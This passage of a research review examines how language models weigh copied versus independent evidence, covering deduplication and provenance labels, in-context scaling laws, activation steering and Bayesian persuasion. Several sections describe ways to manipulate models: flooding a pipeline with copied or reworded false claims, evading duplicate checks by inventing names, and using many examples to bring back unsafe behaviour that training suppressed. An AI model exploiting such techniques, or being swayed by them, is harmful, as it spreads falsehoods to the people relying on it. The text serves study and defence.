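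Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a test around coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An ideal observer who starts by considering every bias of the coin equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses predicts heads on the next toss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is nearly the same after 6 heads in 8 tosses (0.70) as after 48 heads in 64 (0.74). If 16 more tosses include only 4 heads, it falls to 0.42 in the first case but only to 0.65 in the second.

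Li and colleagues call the number of new observations that a belief is worth its weight. They give a model old evidence with various shares of heads, add 16 new tosses with either 25% or 75% heads, and fit a line to its answers:

answer = constant + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = 16 × a / S

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. Dividing a by S also corrects for generally cautious answers, which shrink both numbers by the same factor.

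They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a record of every toss in order, and others a summary of the same tosses, such as the number of heads and tails. The record and the summary give the same evidence about the coin's bias, so both should have a weight of 64. Across the models, the record's weight ranged from 20 to 53 and the summary's from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

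The form of the evidence often affected answers more than the amount. Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses, whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. Models of 27 to 32 billion gave a summary of 64 tosses up to five times the weight of the full record. The wording of the question also mattered when the prompt stated a rate of heads from a source and gave that source's past accuracy. With one question, no new evidence changed the answers. With another that had the same correct answer, the stated rate had the weight of 54 tosses.

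Li and colleagues conclude that these models store an answer without the amount of evidence behind it, and recompute that amount from the prompt each time. The researchers also changed a model's answer by editing its internal vectors, so that no text in the prompt supported the new answer. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses erased the change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place.

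The weights became nearly correct when the models wrote out the counts first. They then treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whatever form the evidence took. Counting also helped a model state what a record contains. Without counting, the three smaller models' estimates moved by at most 0.32 for each unit of change in the share of heads in a 64-toss record. When one of them, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its count of heads first, its estimates moved by 0.96 per unit.

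Writing down a count helps a model only if it counts the right thing. The models' answers followed the number they had written even when it was wrong. None of the records contained copied tosses, but the result suggests that if a model wrote "ten reports" for one report and nine copies, it would probably become more confident in the error. Asking for the number of distinct observations would be safer, if the model can identify them.

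### Removing copies, labelling them, or training on them

A developer can filter out copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that keeps learning from the news, but only from claims that a language model has approved. They grouped reports that a text-matching program identified as copies and showed the approving model only one report from each group. Across four models, this lowered the acceptance rate for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and lowered the rate for true claims by an average of at most 4.2 points.

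Text matching misses reworded reports, so Metales and colleagues added a check for new content. For two similar reports, a program measures what share of the names in the later one don't appear in the earlier one. A rewrite introduces few new names, while a reporter who covered the same event independently usually mentions other people and places. In their tests, the check separated rewrites by language models from independent reports almost perfectly. It worked much less well on news written by people, recognising only 17% of the stories that drew on another report's source without copying its text.

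They then tried both checks on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Before the checks, Phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% when the attacker used exact copies, 14% when a language model rewrote the story, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The check also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for Phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it by inventing names, which takes little effort.

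Keeping one report from each group can also discard information that only the others contain, such as a result that appears only in a trial's second paper. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping retrieved records by the claim they bear on before passing them to the model. Extra copies of a record then don't change the input, so this protection doesn't depend on how the model would react to them. But someone must supply the grouping, and if it puts two independent reports together, the model can't recover the lost evidence.

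Labels avoid that loss by leaving every report in the prompt, but they only work if the model uses them. In tests by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to labels, while phi4 didn't respond to them. An attacker could also add a false label saying that copies are independent. When Metales and colleagues tried this, acceptance didn't rise significantly in any of the four models, perhaps because the models already gave copies too much weight or didn't respond to the label.

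Combining labels with an instruction seems to work better. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial. For each of two further claims, the number of attempts in which it wrongly marked a second paper from the same trial as independent fell from 4 of 5 to 0 of 5. It still gave credit to the paper from a separate trial. Other models responded less consistently. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured record of that evidence increased the influence of an observer's past accuracy by 39 and 47 points.

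Training can teach a model to use labels without a special instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 families of invented cases. Every prompt shows which report each later report came from and how often each source has been right. The training penalises four kinds of error:

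- a wrong probability
- any change in the log-odds after a report that only relays earlier evidence
- a wrong change after a new observation, including one that follows relays
- a change in the answer when the reports come in a different order

After eight relays with no new evidence, the models trained with only the first penalty had shifted by an average of 1.01 and 1.11 in log-odds. A shift of 1.01 takes a claim from a probability of 0.5 to 0.73. With the full training, the shifts were 0.09 and 0.12.

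A model could avoid such shifts by ignoring all new reports, so Huang, Liu and colleagues also compared prompts that differed only in whether a report was described as relayed or as a new observation. A score of 0 means the model responded the same way to both prompts, and 1 means its responses differed by the correct amount. Full training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.78 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.07 to 0.77 in Phi-4-mini. The models had therefore learned to distinguish copies from new evidence. Part of the gain may come from seeing more material, because full training used 13 versions of each case and the simpler training used seven.

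The improvement also held in a simulated feedback loop, in which people repeated the model's own answer back to it more often when it was confident. Errors there were 65% to 91% smaller, depending on the measure and the model. All of these tests included the correct source of every report. Huang, Liu and colleagues treat identifying the sources as a separate problem.

Copies are hardest to tell from independent sources when the sources hide their connection. Several outlets can agree to publish the same false claim, each in its own article with different invented details. Text matching would find no copies, and labels that trace each article to its publisher would show separate origins. Metales and colleagues regard such collusion as an unsolved problem.

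## How behaviour changes as examples accumulate

Distinct worked examples can keep changing a model's output long after copies of one sentence would have stopped doing so, because each example may contain something new. In *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025), a model saw solved examples in the prompt and then had to turn questions about geography into short programs. It wrote exactly the right program for 21.4% of the test questions with 10 examples, 35.7% with 20, 63.2% with 100 and 62.5% with 150. The paper attributes the small drop between 100 and 150 examples to redundant examples, but it could easily be chance, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 280 questions, on which the drop would be two questions.

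On other tasks, performance takes longer to level off. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance on many datasets with large sets of labels was still rising with thousands of examples. A likely reason is that even the thousandth example may show a label used in a way that earlier examples did not.

### The power law

To follow such changes, researchers often track the probability p of the demonstrated answer, which is the answer that continues the pattern in the examples. If the examples turn small letters into capitals and the prompt ends with "c", the demonstrated answer is "C". The usual measure is −ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain of that answer, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and larger when p is lower. Averaged over many prompts with n examples each, it often follows a power law plus a constant:

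average of −ln p = C × n^(−α) + floor

The floor is the value that remains however many examples the prompt contains. It is above zero if the model can't learn the task perfectly or if the examples don't fully determine the answer, as when the task is to guess the last word of a story. C is the distance above the floor after one example, and the exponent α sets how fast that distance shrinks.

The table uses invented values for the letter task, with C = 2, α = 0.5 and a floor of 0.1. The last column converts each average back into a probability.

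| Examples | Average of −ln p | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.225 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the distance above the floor. When both axes are logarithmic, this relationship is a straight line only after the floor is subtracted. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that the same formula describes how undesired behaviour becomes more likely as examples of it accumulate.

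Short prompts contain little information about the floor, so extrapolating from them to long prompts can give wrong results. For example, the first two rows of the table also fit a curve with a floor of 0.3, C = 1.8 and α = 0.585. That curve gives 0.46 at 64 examples instead of 0.35, and a limiting probability of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The formula also fails for a prompt with no examples, because n^(−α) is undefined at n = 0.

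### A rival law from Bayes' rule

The power law describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different law by treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which of several known tasks the examples come from.

The idea that examples help a model choose among tasks it already knows goes back to Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They trained small models on artificial text from five hidden sources, called concepts, each with its own rules for which token tends to follow which. They gave the models prompts with up to 64 short samples from one concept. The models continued a further sample more accurately when the prompt contained more samples or longer ones. More samples didn't help when all the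 training text had come from a single concept, and the models failed on concepts that were absent from their training. These results seem to support the idea in this setting.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a formula in five steps:

1. Before any examples, the model gives each task m a prior probability ρ_m.
2. Under task m, a demonstrated example has probability P_m, so n independent examples have probability P_m^n.
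3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task m after n examples is ρ_m × P_m^n, divided by the sum of the same product over all tasks.
4. The probability of the next example is the average of P_m over the tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities: p = Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^n
5. A model reads tokens, and some examples are longer or more informative than others. An efficiency factor K allows for this by replacing n with K × n.

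With only two tasks, the demonstrated one (1) and an alternative (2), the log-odds of the demonstrated task are

ln(ρ_1 / ρ_2) + K × n × ln(P_1 / P_2)

This is the addition of evidence described at the start of this report, and every example adds the same amount. As an invented case, suppose the task of writing capitals has a prior of 0.02, each example has probability 0.9 under that task and 0.3 under the alternative, and K is 1. The probability of the demonstrated answer is then 0.31 with no examples, 0.39 with two, 0.67 with four and 0.90 with eight. Each example triples the odds of the task, so a prior a hundred times smaller would delay the rise by only about four examples.

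In their proof, Arora and colleagues assume that all n examples are identical but count each one as an independent draw. They point out that other laws for average behaviour, such as the power law, make the same simplification. Because of this simplification, the formula gives the same curve for n different examples and for one example repeated n times, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a model treats the two alike.

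### Which law fits better

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, a bounded version of the power law that levels off near n = 0, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of n. They trained small models on text like that of Xie and colleagues, and also tested seven existing Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on reasoning questions, personality questions and unsafe requests. The table shows each law's typical error as a fraction of the average observed probability.

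| Law | Small models, fitted to all the data | Small models, predicted from the first 5% of each curve | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

When fitted to all the data, the laws performed almost equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead. The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but that advantage depends on the method used to reduce the number of free parameters. A second version had an error of 0.0603, hardly better than the power law, and the full, unreduced version had the largest error, 0.1820.

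For the existing models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Those figures also measure how closely each law fits the observed curves, so they don't show whether the Bayesian law would extrapolate better on models that people use. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The parameters in their law have a meaning, and their fitted values made sense in the small models. The priors were roughly equal, as expected when the five concepts are equally common in the training text, and the efficiency factor tended to rise with the length of the examples.

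### Further training and the prior

Developers train a model further after its initial training, partly to suppress unwanted behaviour. This training could lower the model's prior for a task, or it could change the probabilities P_m and so damage what the model knows about the task. If it only lowers the prior, the behaviour still returns, but after more examples.

Arora and colleagues first trained their small models further on text from one of the five concepts. Small amounts of this training changed the priors much more than the models' knowledge of each concept. Past a threshold, almost all of the prior probability moved to the concept used in this training, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. With enough training, the example probabilities for the other concepts also fell.

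They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. This changed the example probabilities for every concept, and even lowered them for the favoured one. All four laws fitted the resulting curves less well.

Finally, they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. In their fits, this training lowered the priors of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum. They conclude that instruction training in real models changes the prior and leaves the knowledge intact. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one pair of models and on parameters estimated from a law that fits about as well as the alternatives. The results with preference optimisation also show that training can change more than the prior.

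### Log-odds that grow more slowly than the number of examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) combines Bayes' rule with the power law. Its model has only two possibilities, the demonstrated behaviour and everything else, and describes how the log-odds between them change with the number of examples, N.

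They start from the usual sum, in which the log-odds are a starting value b plus the weight of the evidence. Every answer in the prompt fits the demonstrated behaviour and conflicts with the alternative. If each conflict counts equally against the alternative, the evidence grows in proportion to N. Measured curves rise more slowly than this, so Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law and assume that the nth example contributes only A × n^(−α). For α between 0 and 1, adding up these contributions from the first example to the Nth gives approximately

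A / (1 − α) × N^(1−α)

With γ standing for A / (1 − α), the log-odds are

b + γ × N^(1−α)

If α is 0, evidence accumulates in proportion to N, as in the Bayesian law. A larger α discounts later examples more heavily. Bigelow and colleagues chose this discount to match earlier measurements. It does not follow from Bayes' rule, so the formula's success can't show that the discount is rational.

The table gives values of the formula for b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The last column shows what the log-odds would be if every example added as much as the first.

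| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Added by the latest example | Log-odds without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 | – | −4.0 |
| 4 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 16.0 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 47.2 |

The demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than not at 25 examples, the crossover point. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives a general formula:

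N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Starting further from the behaviour increases the number of examples needed to reach the crossover disproportionately. If b is −8 instead of −4, the crossover moves from 25 examples to 100, whereas without a discount it would double from 5 to 10. The crossover is also sensitive to the exponent α. With b at −4, it is at about 15 examples if α is 0.4 and about 56 if α is 0.6. Anyone who uses the crossover as a safety bound therefore needs a precise estimate of α.

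### Activation steering

The full model of Bigelow and colleagues also has a term for activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour without changing its prompt or weights. A researcher runs the language model on two contrasting sets of texts and, for each set, averages the internal vectors at the last token of each text. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction d. The researcher then adds m × d to the vectors in one layer as the language model runs on a new prompt. A positive strength m pushes the model towards the target behaviour, and a negative m pushes it away.

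Bigelow and colleagues assume that the network represents a behaviour as a direction, so that the log-odds of the behaviour depend on how far the internal vector extends along d. Adding m × d then changes the log-odds by a fixed amount for each unit of m, whatever the prompt contains:

log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Steering thus acts like a change in the prior, while examples act as evidence. The two effects add, so steering also moves the crossover point. If a is 2 (another invented value) in the example above, steering with a strength of 1 raises the starting log-odds from −4 to −2 and moves the crossover from 25 examples to about 6. A strength of −1 moves it to about 56.

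The additive rule works only within limits. Of the five personality traits that Bigelow and colleagues tested, three showed a regular effect at steering strengths between −3 and 3, and the other two between −1.5 and 1.5. With much stronger steering, the model's answers approached an equal split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

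### How well the model predicts

The main tests used three traits often called the dark triad (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and two kinds of nihilism. Each trait had 1,000 questions that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. "Yes" matched the trait for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the trait consistently by copying one word from the examples.

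For each trait, Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and drew 100 random sequences of examples for each number. They averaged the probability of the matching answer over these sequences and repeated the procedure at 29 steering strengths. They then fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages.

To test the fit, they repeatedly set aside the data for two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted them from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The corresponding figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to match a trait, and the formula predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

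The formula also worked on a harmless task unrelated to personality. The model had to sort sentences from financial news by sentiment, but each of the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" had the meaning of another. Learning the new labels took many more examples than matching a trait. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. For some of these traits, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than for the main traits.

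These correlations are high, but they come from a fairly easy test. The fitting data always included prompts with up to 128 examples, so the predictions filled gaps between steering strengths and did not extend the curve to longer prompts. A different S-shaped formula might have done as well. Because every point is an average over 100 sequences, the formula may be less accurate for a single prompt.

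For very long prompts, the formula conflicts with the power law that its discount comes from. In the worked example, −ln p falls from 0.087 at 64 examples to 0.00015 at 256, whereas a power law with the same exponent and no floor would only halve it, to 0.043. The belief dynamics model also has no floor, so it implies near-certainty. The power law can include a floor, which would leave a lasting chance of another answer. Measurements well beyond 128 examples could distinguish between the two.

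### One example repeated, or many different ones

Compared with simple addition of evidence, models appear to give distinct examples too little weight and copies too much. In the worked example, 64 distinct examples add 6.4 to the log-odds, but they would add 51.2 if each counted as much as the first. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, gave copies too much weight. A model would make both errors if its response to added text rose quickly and then slowed, whether or not that text contained anything new.

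Direct comparisons suggest that models distinguish repeated examples from new ones when they have to learn a task. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to supply. It was right 69.8% of the time with five short examples, 69.6% with the same five given twice, and 71.4% with ten different examples. The gap between repeated and new examples is under two percentage points and is reported without a margin of error, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

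Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found the same contrast on simple tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. Adding new examples raised accuracy, while repeating existing ones left it largely unchanged. They also examined the model's internal vectors just before it answered. With more distinct examples, the vectors for prompts from the same task were closer together, relative to the distance between vectors for different tasks. Repeating examples had almost no effect on this.

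Averaging explains why. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with one attention layer, random variation in the output shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the n examples are drawn independently. Averaging ten different examples cancels out many of their peculiarities, which averaging ten copies of one example cannot do. Giving a whole set of examples twice also leaves each example's share of the attention within the set about the same, which fits the flat result for GPT-3.

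Repetition still helps in some cases. In *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), a set of tests with images, repeating examples helped Qwen-VL-Chat learn names for pictures, particularly when it had only one example per category. Repetition did not help consistently on other datasets, and the paper suggests that working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for requires varied examples. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes placing copies of the later examples before the first one. Every example can then attend to all the others, which is also why repeating a whole prompt can help. A gain from this would not mean that the model had counted the copies as new evidence.

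Repeating text in a prompt strongly increases the chance that a model reproduces that text, but does little to help it apply a rule to a new input. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and found that the probability of LLaMA-7B completing "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats were enough to make the models they tested far more likely to reproduce even a sequence of random words.

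Copying can also interfere with the rule. In one of Yan and colleagues' illustrations, LLaMA-65B had to judge whether sentences from business news were positive. After examples that repeatedly ended in "True", it answered "True" for a sentence about falling revenue.

These comparisons mostly measure accuracy, which doesn't show how much a repeated example counts relative to a new one. An experimenter could measure this with Bigelow and colleagues' formula by recording the log-odds for prompts with N distinct examples and for prompts with one example repeated N times, then fitting γ and α to each series. If the parameters matched, the model would be treating copies as new examples. If it gave copies no weight, the second curve would be flat after the first example. The test questions should have a different answer from the repeated example, so that copying that answer isn't mistaken for learning.

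### Smooth curves and rational updating

Even an ideal reasoner can produce a smooth, slowing curve, so a curve of this shape doesn't rule out that a model is reasoning about its evidence. In Arora and colleagues' law, each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, and the probability of the demonstrated answer still rises smoothly and levels off.

Even a slowdown in the log-odds can be correct, because examples in a prompt are rarely independent. One person usually wrote or selected them, so they may share that person's mistakes or habits. By the rule for dependent reports given earlier, 100 reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 9.2 independent ones. The square-root discount in the worked example gives nearly the same result, making 100 examples worth 10 times the first. The two discounts can differ more at other numbers of examples, because the value of dependent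 reports levels off while the square root keeps growing. The total at 100 examples is therefore not enough to distinguish sensible caution from a failure to use the evidence.

Averaging over prompts can create a power law as well. Suppose that −ln p falls exponentially on every prompt as examples accumulate, but faster on some prompts than on others. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per example, the average after n examples is

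1 / (1 + 0.1n)

of its starting value. It falls to a half after 10 examples, a tenth after 90 and a hundredth after 990. For large n, this is a power law with α = 1, although no single prompt follows one. Both research groups fitted their formulas to averages, so the curves for individual prompts could be steeper.

Yan and colleagues counted words in more than 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. This is partly because common words appear often everywhere, but names and technical terms also tend to recur. A program that predicts text should therefore assign a higher probability to text as it is repeated. That probability becomes an error only when someone treats it as a judgement about whether the repeated claim is true.

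Changing the examples while keeping their number fixed tests rationality better than the shape of a curve does. If some examples are given wrong answers that follow no pattern, those answers support no particular rival rule, so an ideal reasoner should still find the right rule when they are a minority. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly the same until about 40% of the examples were wrong and then fell quickly, roughly as an ideal reasoner's would.

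If the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one task, an ideal reasoner should reach about the same conclusion in any order, but order affected models' accuracy in several studies. When Jiang and colleagues made a single example wrong, accuracy fell more if that example came late in the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' small models, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Long prompts may reduce the problem, since Bertsch and colleagues found that random shuffling mattered less when there were many examples. Even then, grouping the examples by label lowered performance.

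## Why limits on persuading a Bayesian fail for a reasoner that double-counts

Someone who chooses what evidence to gather can influence even an ideal reasoner, but only up to a limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains the limit with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the full outcome, and the judge knows what he chose.

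Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then look guilty. Each of them has a 0.5 probability of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

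### The limit for an ideal reasoner

The prosecutor can't do better because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average 0.3, her belief before it. Here her belief ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should already have raised it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this requirement, called the martingale property, is the only restriction Bayes' rule puts on the persuader, since for any distribution of later beliefs with the right average, there is an investigation that produces it.

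A general bound follows. Let μ be the probability of a claim before the evidence, and q the chance that the evidence raises it to p or more. The cases that reach p contribute at least q × p to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. The average is μ, so

q ≤ μ / p

A persuader therefore has at most a 20% chance of raising a belief from 0.1 to 0.5. Evidence reaches this limit if it always supports the claim when the claim is true and supports it one time in nine when the claim is false.

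The bound covers true and false claims together. A separate limit, which doesn't depend on the prior, applies to false claims. A result that raises the log-odds by x or more must be at least e^x times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The total probability of such results is at most 1 if the claim is true, so it is at most e^(−x) if the claim is false. Raising the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by nine, so honest evidence can do this for a false claim at most one time in nine.

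### One report, read four times

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and a persuader has one report from a source that is right 65% of the time. A Bayesian reader moves to 0.65 if the report supports the claim and to 0.35 if it doesn't. Copies of the report add no evidence, so the persuader can't bring this reader to 0.9 by repeating it.

A full double-counter adds 0.619 to the log-odds at every reading. Four readings of a favourable report add 2.476, which brings the belief to 0.92. If the persuader shows favourable reports four times and unfavourable ones once, each case occurs half the time, and the average belief afterwards is

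0.5 × 0.922 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.636

For a Bayesian it would be 0.5. The persuader can thus count on a gain of 0.136 before knowing what the report says.

This example violates the martingale property but stays within the μ/p bound, which allows a 56% chance of reaching 0.9 from 0.5. With a lower prior, the reasoner violates the bound too. If the prior is 0.1, the report is favourable in 38% of cases, and reading it four times then raises the belief to 0.57. The belief therefore has a 38% chance of passing 0.5, nearly twice the 20% that the bound allows.

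The persuader can do much more with several reports. Suppose the claim is false and starts at a probability of 0.5, and five independent reports are available. At least one supports the claim 88% of the time. The persuader shows each unfavourable report once and each favourable one eight times. Even if only one is favourable, its eight appearances outnumber the four unfavourable reports by four, and the double-counter again reaches 0.92. The false claim therefore passes 0.9 in 88% of cases, compared with at most 11% for a Bayesian, although the persuader hasn't invented or hidden any reports.

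### Partial double-counting

A reader may give copies some weight, but less than they would give a new report. The table shows the belief after a favourable report for four kinds of reader who start at 0.5.

| Times the report appears | Copies count for nothing | Each copy counts a quarter as much as the original | Each copy counts half as much as the one before | Copies count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
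| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |

A fixed discount only slows persuasion. The reader who gives each copy a quarter of the original's weight passes 0.9 at the twelfth appearance, and more copies can push the belief as close to 1 as the persuader wants. If the weights shrink fast enough with each copy, as in the fourth column, the total effect has a limit.

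With a ceiling, a weaker form of the bound still holds. Suppose repetition can never raise the reader's log-odds more than B above those of a Bayesian who has seen the same evidence. To bring this reader to p, the evidence must bring the Bayesian to at least p′, where

log-odds of p′ = log-odds of p − B

The chance of success is then at most μ/p′. For the reader in the fourth column with one report, B is 0.619, so the chance of going from 0.1 to 0.5 is at most 0.1/0.35, or 29%. As B grows, μ/p′ soon exceeds 1 and the bound becomes useless.

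### Which premise fails

In a later review, Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to decision makers who "understand how information is generated" and respond rationally. Little (2023) likewise defines a rational target as one who knows the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who knew that the persuader repeats favourable reports would learn no more from seeing a report four times than from seeing it once. A double-counter doesn't know the strategy and treats the repeats as four separate observations, which is the same kind of error as persuasion bias in people.

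The arithmetic of a reasoner that double-counts would be right if the reports were independent. Under its own assumptions, its expected future belief equals its present one, so it can be internally consistent and still easy to manipulate. Someone can detect the error only by comparing those assumptions with how the reports were produced.

A wrong prior is a different fault from double-counting. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a probability of 0.7, although such claims are true only half the time, but counts evidence correctly. One report moves that probability to 0.81 or 0.56, with an average of 0.68, which is slightly closer to the true rate. Copies of the report don't change it further, and the e^(−x) limit still holds because it doesn't involve the prior.

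Double-counting differs from random noise because averaging many answers doesn't remove the error. A reader whose answers scatter randomly around the right belief may sometimes answer too high, at 0.9, but the average of many answers is right, and a persuader can't choose the direction of the error.

### Tests of the martingale property in language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property by letting models extend their own data. They gave a model n results, such as coin flips, and had it write further results one at a time, each of which stayed in the prompt. These invented results contain no information about the coin. A single run may drift up or down, but over many runs the prediction should stay the same on average:

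P(result n + 1 is z, given the first n) = P(result n + k is z, given the first n)

They illustrate the danger with a company that is halfway through a headache drug trial and uses a model to fill in the missing patients. If the model violates the property, filling in those patients changes its predictions on average, even though the company has learned nothing new.

The models included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 real coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian program while writing 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. When the models wrote 100 more flips, they strayed outside that range more often. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude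 that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They acknowledge that small errors accumulate over a long run. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore kept the runs fairly short and made their measures less sensitive to outliers. Failures on short runs are better evidence against Bayesian updating in general than failures on long ones. Some early drift may be hard to avoid, since *Position* (2025) reports slight violations over the first few steps even in networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction.

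Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answered the same question repeatedly, with all earlier answers left in the prompt. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers drawn separately from the model reduced the drift, as did further training that pushed the model's early predictions towards its own later ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the violation is largely temporary in this setting.

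However, the settled answers were often worse. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly but 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long unaided list. The list prompt included a mixed sequence of letters as a format example, which may have encouraged the model to vary its answers. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

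A program that only repeats one of its earlier answers, chosen at random, can also satisfy the property. After three As and one B, it says A with probability 0.75. This probability rises to 0.8 if the next answer is A and falls to 0.6 if it is B. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is still 0.75. The program passes the test even though its answers don't depend on the question. Since language models readily copy from their prompts, a list of answers whose proportions settle is weak evidence that a model has a stable belief.

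### Predictable changes during reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may also change its belief, and that change should not be predictable from where it started. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

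change in belief = constant + M × earlier belief

A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called belief entrenchment. Across six models, three domains and three kinds of instruction, M was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. M averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. With an M of 0.1, two beliefs 0.5 apart move a further 0.05 apart in one step. An instruction to think critically made almost no difference overall. Debate between two copies of a model gave less consistent results, and none of the 18 scores for debates on forecasting differed significantly from zero.

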